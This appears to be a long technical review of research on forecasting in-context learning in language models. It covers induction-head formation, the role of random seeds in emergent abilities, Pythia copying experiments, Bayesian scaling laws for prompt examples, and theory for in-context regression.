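The formula assumes induction heads will form, but whether they do depends on the text. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, and more than 95 percent of passages that short contained no repeated pair of words. Aoyama and colleagues then kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of passages with a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they appeared. The heads did not form when only 30 percent of the passages had a repeated pair.

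To locate the boundary, they used two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of those tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Consider this ten-word passage:

```
the cat saw the dog and the cat ran off
```

Three of the ten words repeat an earlier word (the second and third "the" and the second "cat"), so the frequency is 30 percent. Of those three, only the third "the" is followed by a word that also followed an earlier "the", so the reliability is 33 percent.

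Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. They generated the text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages. The boundary between models with strong induction heads and models without them was close to

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

If 1 percent of tokens are repeats, about 89 percent of those repeats must have a familiar continuation for in-context learning to appear. The requirement falls to 37 percent if 10 percent of tokens are repeats, and to 20 percent if half are. The model learns more from a few repeated tokens with predictable continuations than from many with unpredictable ones.

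These numbers don't carry over to real text. Aoyama and colleagues found that 1,024-token passages from their web data have an average frequency of 46 percent and a reliability of 14 percent. Models trained on that data do form induction heads, although by the equation they would need a reliability of about 21 percent. A likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven. A surname that has followed "Zadie" once will probably follow it again, whereas almost anything can follow "the". The artificial text used the same repetition rates for every word, and the researchers leave open whether this is realistic.

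Other properties of the data mattered near the boundary. Aoyama and colleagues also built nine artificial languages. With a frequency of 10 percent and a reliability of 30 percent, only one of the nine produced induction heads. That language had skewed word frequencies, words that fell into categories, and a dependence of each word on the one before. With much more repetition, the skew and the categories made no difference. Chan and colleagues had also found that a skewed distribution helps, though in their case it helped a model keep both kinds of learning.

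### What the formula does not predict

Given the batch size, the context length and how repetitive the text is, a forecaster can estimate when a copying circuit will start to form. That estimate is very little help in predicting how well the finished model will do a real task from a few examples. According to the formula, Pythia's induction heads start to form within the first 0.3 percent of training, but few-shot accuracy keeps rising long after that. The formula also doesn't cover function vector heads, which seem to matter more for few-shot accuracy than induction heads do.

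Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form induction heads earlier end up better at in-context learning. Forming the heads earlier does not always lead to a lower final loss. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of text, larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates, but the final loss was lowest with a batch size of 64 and rose with larger batches.

Model size also matters more for whole tasks than for the timing of induction heads. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from the loss law. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 1 billion parameters would have a loss of 2.17 after training on unlimited text, which is higher than the 2.13 that a model with 10 billion parameters reaches after 200 billion tokens. If the law holds that far, the larger model must learn something from the text that the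 smaller one never will.

Huang and colleagues argue that the tasks only larger networks learn are the rare and complex ones. In their simplified model, a network has room for a limited number of features, and each feature's usefulness is its strength multiplied by how often its task occurs. Suppose one task makes up 90 percent of the data and another 10 percent, and each has two features, with strengths of 1 and 0.25. The usefulness of the common task's features is then 0.9 and 0.225, and that of the rare task's features is 0.1 and 0.025. A network with room for two features will use both for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A network with room for three will start to learn the rare task.

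Small networks can learn a rare task briefly, but then they lose it. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little whenever the task appeared, but updates for the common tasks then overwrote it. Wide networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it the next time the task appeared.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with new tasks added at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. These experiments tested what models learn from training data, so they don't measure in-context learning directly. But a small model can't recognise a task in a prompt if it never learned that task.

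If this view is right, the model size at which a few-shot ability appears depends partly on how common the task is in the training data. Adding more examples of the task could make the ability appear in a smaller model. To forecast that size, a developer would need to know how complex the task is and how often it occurs in the training data, and the scaling law for loss includes neither quantity.

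## The view that chance decides which models acquire an ability

Before training starts, a program fills the model's parameters with random numbers and shuffles the training text. Both steps depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the random number generator. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that the seed can determine whether a model acquires an ability. When they trained networks of one size many times, changing only the seed, the results often fell into two clusters, successes and failures. Larger networks usually had better odds of success. Developers normally train one model per size, so a gradual improvement in the odds can look like a sudden jump in ability.

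### How gradual odds produce a jump

Suppose successful runs score 90 percent on some test, failed runs score 5 percent, and only the chance of success changes with model size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score over many runs | Most likely score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| Third | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

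The most likely score jumps by 85 points between the second and third sizes, which is where the mean rises least.

A developer who trains one model at each size sees only four results, not either column. With these odds, about 51 percent of such series would show a single clean jump. The jump could come at any of the three steps, so two developers could report different thresholds for the same ability. In another 41 percent, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show no such reversal, but its sizes were far apart, and the odds could have risen from almost zero to near certainty between two of them.

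Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers of different sizes to count, then plotted the results for each seed number across model sizes. Of the 250 seeds, the two most extreme were one that gave a sharp jump and one that gave a nearly straight line. As the researchers note, the same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes, so each curve is one random result per size.

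### Addition beyond the training length

In their main experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. To make the task learnable, they marked the digits' positions and had the model write its answer starting with the last digit. They counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly right.

The smallest networks all failed. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the width was fixed at eight attention heads per layer, and at two heads per layer when the depth was fixed at six layers. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes to be the minimum capacity that the task requires. The two clusters appeared abruptly at these sizes, without a stage in which all the runs improved a little. Above the minimum, the share of runs scoring over 20 percent rose gradually with size, and so did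 the average score of those runs. The most common score stayed low until a larger size, then rose sharply. Some runs failed even among the largest networks.

If chance decides which models acquire an ability, the size at which the ability first appears can be larger than the size a model needs. If scale itself brings the ability, the two sizes are roughly the same. In the addition experiment, much smaller networks could learn the task but usually didn't, so a researcher with one run per size would have overestimated the minimum.

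On the counting task, mean accuracy on sequences longer than any in training fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. Among the runs that succeeded, accuracy kept rising with width, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success at intermediate widths.

The researchers also used a continuous score to rule out an effect of strict scoring. For each sum, they took the loss on the worst-predicted token, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The runs still formed clusters. But this score doesn't measure progress on any token except the worst, so it could exaggerate the gap between runs.

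### Retraining part of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 random seeds for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

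When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, nearly all the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. Guessing would score 25 percent, so these models weren't giving valid answers. At a 10 percent share, the models formed two clusters, one still near zero and one at 25 percent or above. When the share was above 20 percent, every run scored around chance or better. The larger model reached that level in every run with a share of only 10 percent.

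The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with loss on the MMLU answers. For the smaller model at 10 percent, a dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text across runs had a single smooth peak. Two runs with similar training loss could therefore fall into different clusters on MMLU.

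This is good evidence that scoring didn't create the clusters. It is weaker evidence about how language models acquire knowledge, because the main difference between the clusters was whether a model could answer in the right format. The original Qwen models could already do that, so the experiment tested how well damaged models relearn a skill. The larger model also went through its training data five times, compared with twice for the smaller one, so extra training rather than size may account for some of the larger model's reliability.

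### Two rules that fit the same data

An experiment on grammar shows that failed runs may have learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules fit the training questions, but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule produces a grammatical question.

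With three layers, most of the 80 runs got about 70 percent of such test sentences right, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Adding layers made the models more consistent but did not determine which rule they learned. With six layers, most runs got all the sentences right, but some got them all wrong because they had learned the first rule.

Both rules produce correct answers on the training questions, so minimizing the training loss does little to select one over the other. The same is true of addition, where the runs had converged on sums of the lengths used in training. In both cases the researchers tested how a model generalizes to new kinds of input. Chance may matter less for an ability that directly lowers the training loss.

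### Fully pretrained models

The best check on ordinary language models uses the Pythia family. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added training runs to bring the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models at these five sizes for individual abilities, again with ten seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned to finish copying a string of numbers, but all ten models did at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

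In a training run of a 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Because this probability is a continuous score, strict scoring doesn't explain the jump. The researchers then took attention patterns from the first snapshot that could do the task and inserted them into the previous snapshot. Patterns from at most 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This links chance to circuits, because the earlier model could already do most of the computation but its heads weren't yet attending to the right tokens.

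More heads may help, as in Singh and colleagues' network, because each one is in effect a separate search for a useful pattern. If each head has an independent 5 percent chance of finding it, at least one succeeds in 34 percent of models with 8 heads and 96 percent of models with 64. Baherwani and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which each output depends on a fixed subset of 16 input bits. The model could learn the task with subsets of 3 bits, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps with subsets of 8. There are 560 possible subsets of 3 bits and 12,870 of 8, so the harder task has far more patterns to search. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right bits, the model learned the harder version in under 1,000 steps. Splitting the same width into more, smaller heads also helped, even down to heads with a single dimension, though heads that small slowed learning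 on a second task.

The Pythia result depends heavily on the prompt. "All ten" applies to a single string of numbers. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several strings on the 410-million-parameter models, they included only runs that could copy all of them, and their table lists seven runs. The moment of learning also varied from string to string within the same run. Ten seeds are too few to map two clusters. The Pythia seeds also change both the starting parameters and the order of the text, so the runs can't be used to tell which of these matters.

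Van der Wal and colleagues found, more reassuringly, that accuracy in their fifty runs was similar across seeds at each size on the four multiple-choice tests where the models beat chance. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked during training. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Runs with the same average accuracy can evidently get different questions right, and an ability that affects a few questions could be present in some runs and absent in others without changing the average.

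### Why induction heads are reliable

Chance has much less influence on induction heads. When Aoyama and colleagues checked three seeds, the heads formed at nearly the same point each time. The kind of model they used doesn't explain this, since Baherwani and colleagues found that the Pythia models learned to complete a repeated word early, even when small, but learned to copy a string of numbers later and sometimes not at all.

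One possible reason is that repeated phrases occur on almost every page, so every run gets a steady signal to form induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports this. The passages that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in a 100-step window. A circuit that needs no particular passage is less affected by the order of the training data.

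Timing could also reconcile the two findings. Suppose the time an ability takes to form varies between seeds by up to 30 percent either way. In a training run of 143,000 steps, every finished model will have an ability that typically forms after 1,000 steps, but only about half will have one that typically forms after 143,000. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports such variation in six sizes of model with three seeds each. The step at which models learned hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but every run learned them, and always after the easy ones.

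If runs differ only in when they acquire an ability, failed runs should succeed with more training. That seems unlikely for the grammar models, because the wrong rule already fits their training questions. Nobody has checked whether more training would teach small Pythia models to copy when they have failed to learn it.

### The step to frontier models

The evidence for two clusters comes from toy networks and from language models with some of their layers replaced. No published experiment has trained a frontier model many times. Replacing only some layers could understate how much independent runs would vary, because the runs share most of their starting parameters. It could also overstate the variation, because the short retraining leaves the runs on the edge of success, where small differences matter most.

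Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test at a larger scale in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting parameters. Final scores were close together. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the mean was 70.1 percent and the standard deviation was 0.12 points. On ARC Challenge, the standard deviation was 0.87 points. These figures give little support to Zhao and colleagues, who cite this work as a sign that runs can vary widely even at larger scales.

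The ten runs don't refute the two-cluster account either, because they ended too early. On standard MMLU, where the model picks a letter, all ten models were still near chance. A single 13-billion-parameter model that was trained for longer jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous score. When the ten models had to choose between the full texts of the answers, they averaged 37.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. They had reliably learned some of the material but not yet the letter format, which is the skill that separated the clusters in the Qwen experiment.

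*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports larger differences. Across eight seeds, models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens varied greatly in benchmark accuracy, even when the researchers kept the data in the same order. Accuracy on HellaSwag was again fairly stable. However, eight results are rarely enough to distinguish two clusters from wide variation.

### What repeated runs would have to show

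A direct test would continue Madaan and colleagues' ten runs past the point where MMLU scores jump. By the usual 6ND estimate, training ten such models on a trillion tokens each would take about 4.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a third more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If all ten scores jumped at about the same point, chance would matter little for this ability. If all ten jumped but at widely different points, chance would affect the timing, and the number of models with the ability would depend on when the developer stopped training. If some scores never jumped, even with much longer training, that would support the stronger claim that identical runs can end up with different abilities.

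To test the claim about scale, researchers would need to repeat this at several model sizes, using a continuous score. The results would support the claim if the share of successful runs rose gradually with size while individual models still fell into separate clusters. If half the runs at a given size succeed, ten runs would almost certainly include both successes and failures. Ten runs would often miss a rare failure, however. If one run in ten fails, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten succeed, and researchers would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The same arithmetic applies to rare successes in small models, which would be the earliest sign that a larger model will probably have the ability.

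## How far in-context learning itself can be predicted

Without repeated runs of that kind, researchers have looked for regular patterns in how results from single runs vary with training time, model size and the number of examples in the prompt. The patterns are clearest for the number of examples. For training time and model size, they depend heavily on the task, and two versions of the same task can follow quite different curves.

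### Six tasks on ten models

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on six tasks. Four of the tasks use random tokens, so that no model could have memorised the prompts in pretraining. The other two also require knowledge, such as German words or capital cities.

The simplest task is copying. A random sequence appears, some unrelated tokens follow, and then the sequence starts again:

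```
lamp forty river quick stone yes window lamp forty river
```

The right continuation is "quick". The table lists the other five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying across a gap | Copy as before, although each occurrence of the sequence has different random tokens inserted in it |
| Word position | Infer from examples which word of a list to repeat, such as the last of four |
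| Word content | Infer which words go with which labels, then label a new list that contains one of those words |
| Translation | Translate a common noun, such as "dog" into "Hund", after several examples |
| Counterfactual | Name a country's capital after the prompt has swapped it with another country's |

A counterfactual prompt might read "If Japan and Kenya swapped capitals, Japan's capital would be Nairobi and Kenya's capital would be". The answer, "Tokyo", appears nowhere in the prompt and contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

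Niu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts per task and counted an answer as right only if the right token was the model's most probable next token.

### Copying and model size

The next table gives percent accuracy on five versions of the random-token tasks. The repeated pattern is 20 tokens long in the first two columns and a single token in the third. In the last column, each list contains ten irrelevant words.

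| Parameters | Copying, long pattern | Copying across a 10-token gap | Copying, 1-token pattern | Last of four words | Word content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| 31 million | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| 70 million | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| 160 million | 60.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| 410 million | 99.2 | 43.2 | 69.4 | 62.6 | 65.7 |
| 1 billion | 99.7 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
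| 1.4 billion | 99.7 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 66.9 |
| 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 73.4 | 61.7 | 89.3 | 60.5 |
| 6.9 billion | 99.8 | 50.4 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 68.3 |
| 12 billion | 100.0 | 64.8 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

Accuracy on the long pattern rose from 2.4 to 99.2 percent as model size increased about sixfold, from 70 to 410 million parameters. The 70-million-parameter model did no better than random guessing among the 41 different tokens in its prompt. Someone who saw only the three smallest models' results would have had no reason to expect near-perfect copying at 410 million parameters.

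Strict scoring may exaggerate this jump. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads even in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and these heads may raise the right token's probability without making it the most probable. Log-probabilities at each size would show whether copying improved before accuracy did, but Niu and colleagues compare the sizes by accuracy.

The curves above 410 million parameters are harder to explain. Accuracy on copying across a gap falls from 73.4 percent at 2.8 billion parameters to 50.4 percent at 6.9 billion. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts can't account for the drop. But the 6.9-billion-parameter model is 15 points better than the 2.8-billion-parameter model at copying after a single token. Each size has only one training run here, so the random seed may explain these differences.

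The gap shouldn't matter to the simple kind of induction head, which needs only the token just before the answer to find it. In this task, that token is the same both times. The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 99.9 percent with no tokens in the gap and 50.4 percent with ten, so it must rely on more of the preceding text than that one token.

Accuracy on some versions of the tasks hardly improves with model size. On word content with ten irrelevant words, where guessing between the two labels would score 50 percent, the 12-billion-parameter model beat the 410-million-parameter one by only 1.2 points. When the word to repeat was the second or third of four, the largest model scored 22.4 and 29.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from picking a word at random.

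A curve fitted to Pythia would also mispredict a different model family. Niu and colleagues ran the same tests on four LLaMA models. The smallest, with about 1 billion parameters, scored 92.7 percent on copying across a gap, far above every Pythia model. But it scored only 34.9 percent at repeating the first of four words, where the Pythia model of similar size scored 72.3 percent. Later training can also affect scores. On a version of the gap task with a shorter pattern, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 93.7 percent before it was trained to follow instructions and 73.0 percent after.

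### A jump between two snapshots

Pythia's developers saved each model at training steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. In the 12-billion-parameter model, copying accuracy stayed close to zero up to step 512, but by step 1,000 the model could copy some sequences. Niu and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the right token, which declined for a while and then rose sharply between steps 512 and 1,000. A forecaster who extrapolated even this continuous score from step 512 would have predicted a further decline.

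Niu and colleagues think that this jump is the phase change that Olsson and colleagues described. But the snapshots may be too far apart to show a jump. Pythia models process about a billion tokens between the snapshots at steps 512 and 1,000, and the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form at around step 390. The true curve could be steep but smooth. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they know of no public models with snapshots closer together.

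The date also depends on which tokens the test uses. Counting how often each token appeared in the training text would have taken too much computing, so each token's number in the vocabulary was used as a rough guide to its rarity. This works because the program that divides text into tokens builds its vocabulary by merging the most common character sequences first.

The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to copy common tokens before rare ones. Across the larger Pythia models, the correlation between a token's rarity and copying accuracy had a magnitude of about 0.95 at around step 1,000. It fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there. More parameters did not close the gap between common and rare tokens either. This result limits the claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads complete a repeated pair whatever its tokens are.

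This gap opened at the same time in all the models studied and settled at a similar level, which makes it one of the more regular results in the data. Niu and colleagues excluded every model under 410 million parameters from this part of the work because, they say, those models showed no competence at copying. But the 160-million-parameter model copied 45 to 60 percent of the longer patterns. It is the only model in the family that was partway through the rise, so studying it might have revealed the most about how copying develops.

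Accuracy on easier and harder versions of a task also peaked and dipped at the same training steps. A cointegration test, which checks whether series keep a stable long-term relationship, confirmed the pattern. A developer could use an easy version to track a hard one during a run. But she would first need some scores on the hard version to learn how far behind it is, which she can get only once the model can partly do the task.

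### A scaling law for translation

Translation behaved differently. It showed no rapid rise between steps 512 and 1,000 and kept improving well into the later part of training. It also improved steadily with model size. Niu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to this improvement and concluded that complex kinds of in-context learning develop gradually and predictably. They print the law as

performance ∼ −2.77 × 10^−7 × N^0.6675

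where N is the model's size. As printed, it can't describe a rising accuracy, because the minus sign makes every value negative and larger models worse. Dropping the sign doesn't fix it. If N is the number of parameters, the formula then gives 0.28 for 1 billion parameters, 1.02 for 6.9 billion and 1.48 for 12 billion. Reading these as shares of right answers puts the two largest models above 100 percent, and reading them as percentages puts all the models close to zero. A sign or a constant may have gone missing. Niu and colleagues published the paper in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in October 2025.

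Even a corrected formula would describe results rather than forecast them. Niu and colleagues don't report fitting it to the smaller models to predict a larger one. They also measured each model by its best snapshot out of about 150, which removes any decline late in training from the data. Forecasters usually want to know how good the finished model will be.

The results on the counterfactual task count against the general conclusion that complex in-context learning is predictable. This task is arguably harder than translation, the other complex task, and accuracy on it fluctuated so much that the curves remain uneven after averaging over five snapshots. The evidence for the conclusion therefore comes mainly from translation.

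Progress on translation may also look smoother than it is. The task draws on a list of 200 nouns, and if the model learned each one suddenly but at a different time, the average would still rise gradually. Plotting each noun separately would show whether this happens.

Niu and colleagues also argue that in-context learning should count as predictable because tests can detect it after only 1,000 steps. Early detection makes it easy to monitor, but doesn't show that anyone can predict when it will appear or how strong it will become.

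Researchers looked for a steadier signal inside the 12-billion-parameter model. The model's last operation multiplies a vector by a matrix to give every token a score. They split this matrix into 5,120 independent directions and measured how much each one alone raised the right token's score. The strongest direction's contribution peaked at around training step 1,000. The number of strong directions grew until about step 20,000, then slowly declined. Each of these two curves had nearly the same shape across all six tasks.

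The signal follows the same course for copying and translation, which limits its use in forecasting. By step 1,000 the model was copying, but most of its improvement in translation was still to come. A developer can't use the signal to tell which of the two tasks the model is about to learn.

### A formula for the number of examples

Once training ends, the number of examples in the prompt is the only one of the three axes that can still vary, and it is cheap to test. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for it from a simple idea. Suppose that a model can do a fixed set of tasks and starts with a probability for each one being the task in the prompt. Every example then changes these probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. After n examples, the expected probability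 of the next right answer is

p(n) = Σ ρ_m × P_m^(Kn + 1) ÷ Σ ρ_m × P_m^(Kn)

where both sums run over the tasks, and

- ρ_m is the prior, the probability of task m before the model has read any examples
- P_m is the probability that task m gives to an example like those in the prompt
- K is the efficiency, or how much evidence each example provides. With K = 2, one example counts as two.

The product ρ_m × P_m^(Kn) combines the initial probability of task m with how well the task fits the examples so far. Dividing this product by its sum over all tasks gives the task's current probability. The extra 1 in the numerator's exponent multiplies that probability by the probability of the next example under task m.

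Suppose a prompt lists English words with their Italian translations, and the model allows for only two tasks, translation into Spanish with a prior of 0.99 and translation into Italian with a prior of 0.01. The right answers have a probability of 0.8 under the Italian task and 0.2 under the Spanish one, since some words are the same in both languages. K is 1.

| Examples | Probability of the Italian task | Probability of the next right answer |
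|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 4% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 72% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 75% |
| 6 | 98% | 79% |

Each example is four times as probable under the Italian task, so it multiplies the odds in favour of Italian by four. The odds start at 1:99 and rise to 4:99 after one example, 16:99 after two, and so on. The first example barely changes the probability of Italian, and the third and fourth change it most, although each provides the same amount of evidence.

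Halving K means the model needs twice as many examples to reach the same point on the curve. Lowering the Italian prior from 1 percent to 0.01 percent moves the curve about 3.3 examples to the right without changing its shape. The 0.8 is a ceiling that more examples cannot raise. Two models that perform equally badly with one example could therefore improve by very different amounts with more examples, depending on whether the low score comes from a low prior or a low ceiling.

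### Bayesian curves against power laws

Earlier researchers had described the effect of more examples with a power law:

−log p(n) = C × n^−α + F

Here F is the loss that remains no matter how long the prompt is, and C and α set how much examples can reduce the loss and how quickly they do so. Under this law, each added example reduces the loss by less than the one before. In the Italian prompt, however, the second example lowers the loss by 0.24 nats and the third by 0.43. The two laws should differ most on tasks with a low prior, where examples seem useless at first and then help a lot.

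Arora and colleagues compared the laws on small transformers they trained on artificial text from five random processes, which served as the tasks. They fitted each law to the whole curve, then to only the first tenth of the points to predict the rest. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability.

| Law | Constants to fit for five tasks | Error, whole curve | Error, predicting the last 90% |
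|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, full version | 31 | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| Bayesian, first simplified version | 16 | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Bayesian, second simplified version | 16 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Power law | 15 | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Power law with an upper bound | 20 | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Logistic curve | 20 | 2.8% | 6.7% |

All six laws fit the whole curve about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the models do anything Bayesian. The laws differ in how well they predict, and the full Bayesian law, which has the most constants, predicts worst by far. Twenty of its constants are probabilities of one task's examples under another task. These matter only while the model is still identifying the task, so the curves barely constrain them.

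The simplified versions solve this by forcing groups of those probabilities to be equal. They differ only in which probabilities they group, yet one predicts better than the power law and the other worse. Arora and colleagues present the better one as the winner, which would be more convincing if they had chosen the grouping before seeing the errors. The safer conclusion is that several simple curves, fitted to a tenth of the data, can predict the rest with an error of 5 to 8 percent, which is still good by the standards of this field.

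The fitted constants also make sense. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected given that the five processes supplied equal shares of the training text. Efficiency, K, roughly increased with the number of layers and with the length of each example. If K followed a regular law in model size, a forecaster could use small models to predict how quickly a larger one would learn from its prompt, but these fits show only a rough increase.

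The formula doesn't predict which models will be able to learn from the prompt. In this experiment, only transformers with three or more layers could, and the researchers left out the smaller ones when they averaged the errors. Loss on held-out text also fell sharply at three layers. It was 1.83 with one layer, 1.85 with two, 1.38 with three and 1.33 with sixteen. Such a change would be harder to see in ordinary text.

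Further training can also make these laws less accurate. Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a common method, to train some of their small models to prefer certain outputs over others. Every law then had an error of at least 22 percent, even when fitted to the whole curve. Developers give most commercial models some training of this kind, so a law that works on a freshly pretrained model may not work on the released version.

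In the same paper, Arora and colleagues also report accurate predictions for real language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They use the formula to study whether safety training removes an unwanted behaviour or only lowers its prior. Their claims about accuracy vary between versions of the paper. In one abstract they say the Bayesian laws match or exceed the accuracy of earlier ones, while in another they claim only that their law "matches existing scaling laws in accuracy".

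A model can change methods as its context grows, whereas Bayesian updating assumes that it uses one method throughout and only changes its estimate of the task. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* reports that the behaviour of models trained on an artificial task was a mixture of four methods. Some retrieved a process from training, and others inferred a new one from the context. Changing only the length of the context or the amount of training could change which method dominated, sometimes sharply. If the dominant method changes with context length, a curve fitted to short prompts would describe a method that the model no longer uses on long ones.

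Measurements inside the model might help predict a late rise in accuracy. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced a circuit for following abstract rules in three families of language model. The circuit was already working when prompts had so few examples that accuracy was still low. Copying activity from prompts with a different number of examples into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent, so the model could nearly do the task after one example despite its low score.

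### What theory derives for regression

A theory that derived the curves from the training process would give better grounds for extending them than a good fit does. The closest result so far is for in-context regression, the kind of task Raventós and colleagues studied, in which each prompt contains numerical examples of a hidden linear rule. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a transformer simple enough to solve on paper. Its attention heads omit the nonlinear step that normally turns matching scores into weights. In effect, each layer corrects an estimate of the rule once, so a model with more layers can make more corrections.

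The answer depended on the training data. In one setting, the inputs had the same correlations in every prompt. The model stored these correlations in its parameters, and with long prompts a single layer was as good as many. But its error grew when the correlations changed. In another setting, the correlations differed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to learn a general method. More layers then helped even with unlimited examples, and the loss followed

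loss ≈ c_t × t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_N × N^(−νβ) + c_L × L^(−β) + c_P × P^(−νβ)

where t is the number of training steps, N the width of the model, L the number of layers and P the number of examples. The constants ν and β describe how hard the regression problem is. This has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law, with the number of examples as one of its inputs.

Take ν = 2 and β = 1, and set the four multipliers to 1. A model with width 10 and 4 layers, trained for 1,000 steps and given 20 examples, has a loss of 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.0025, or about 0.363. Doubling the number of examples lowers it only to 0.361. Doubling the number of layers lowers it to 0.238. When the model is too shallow, a longer prompt can't make up for it, so a curve that levels off as examples are added doesn't prove that the examples have nothing more to teach. (The sum is an approximation. Bordelon and colleagues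 derive each power law for the case where the other three quantities are unlimited.)

Even in this simple setting, details of training change the forecast. The formula above applies when training adjusts the combined effect of the attention weights directly. When it adjusts the weight matrices separately, as real training does, the exponent for training time goes from β/(2 + β) to 5β/(5β + 2). With β = 1, the exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.71, so halving the training-time term takes about 2.6 times as many steps instead of 8.

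Separate matrices also produce a delay at the start. While the weights are small, they grow at a rate proportional to the fourth power of their size. At that rate, halving their initial size makes the initial wait about eight times as long. The product of three parts in the toy model of an induction head behaves similarly. The smooth power law in training time applies only after the wait, so a system can start learning suddenly and still follow an exact scaling law later.

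This setting differs greatly from language. Bordelon and colleagues name the linear rules and linear attention as their main limitation, though they report similar behaviour in small models with ordinary attention. Their model also gets new tasks at every training step, so their results don't show whether a model trained on a limited set of tasks would memorise them or learn a general method. That difference determined the outcome in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. Nobody knows how to measure ν or β for a task such as translation, where the model also has to recall words from pretraining.

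### Experiments that would settle it

For copying, the missing evidence takes little compute to collect. By the usual 6ND estimate, training a model of 410 million parameters for 1,000 Pythia steps takes about 5 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/60,000 of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A university group could train many such models, with several sizes between 70 and 410 million parameters and several seeds for each size. The smaller models would need longer training, because the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had only partly learned to copy by the end of its training.

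Saving a snapshot every ten steps would give nearly 50 between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has none. If log-probability rose over many of those snapshots, and the timing of the rise followed a formula across model sizes, the jump would be a steep but predictable curve. If it rose within one or two snapshots, at a different time for each seed, sparse snapshots would no longer be enough to explain the jump.

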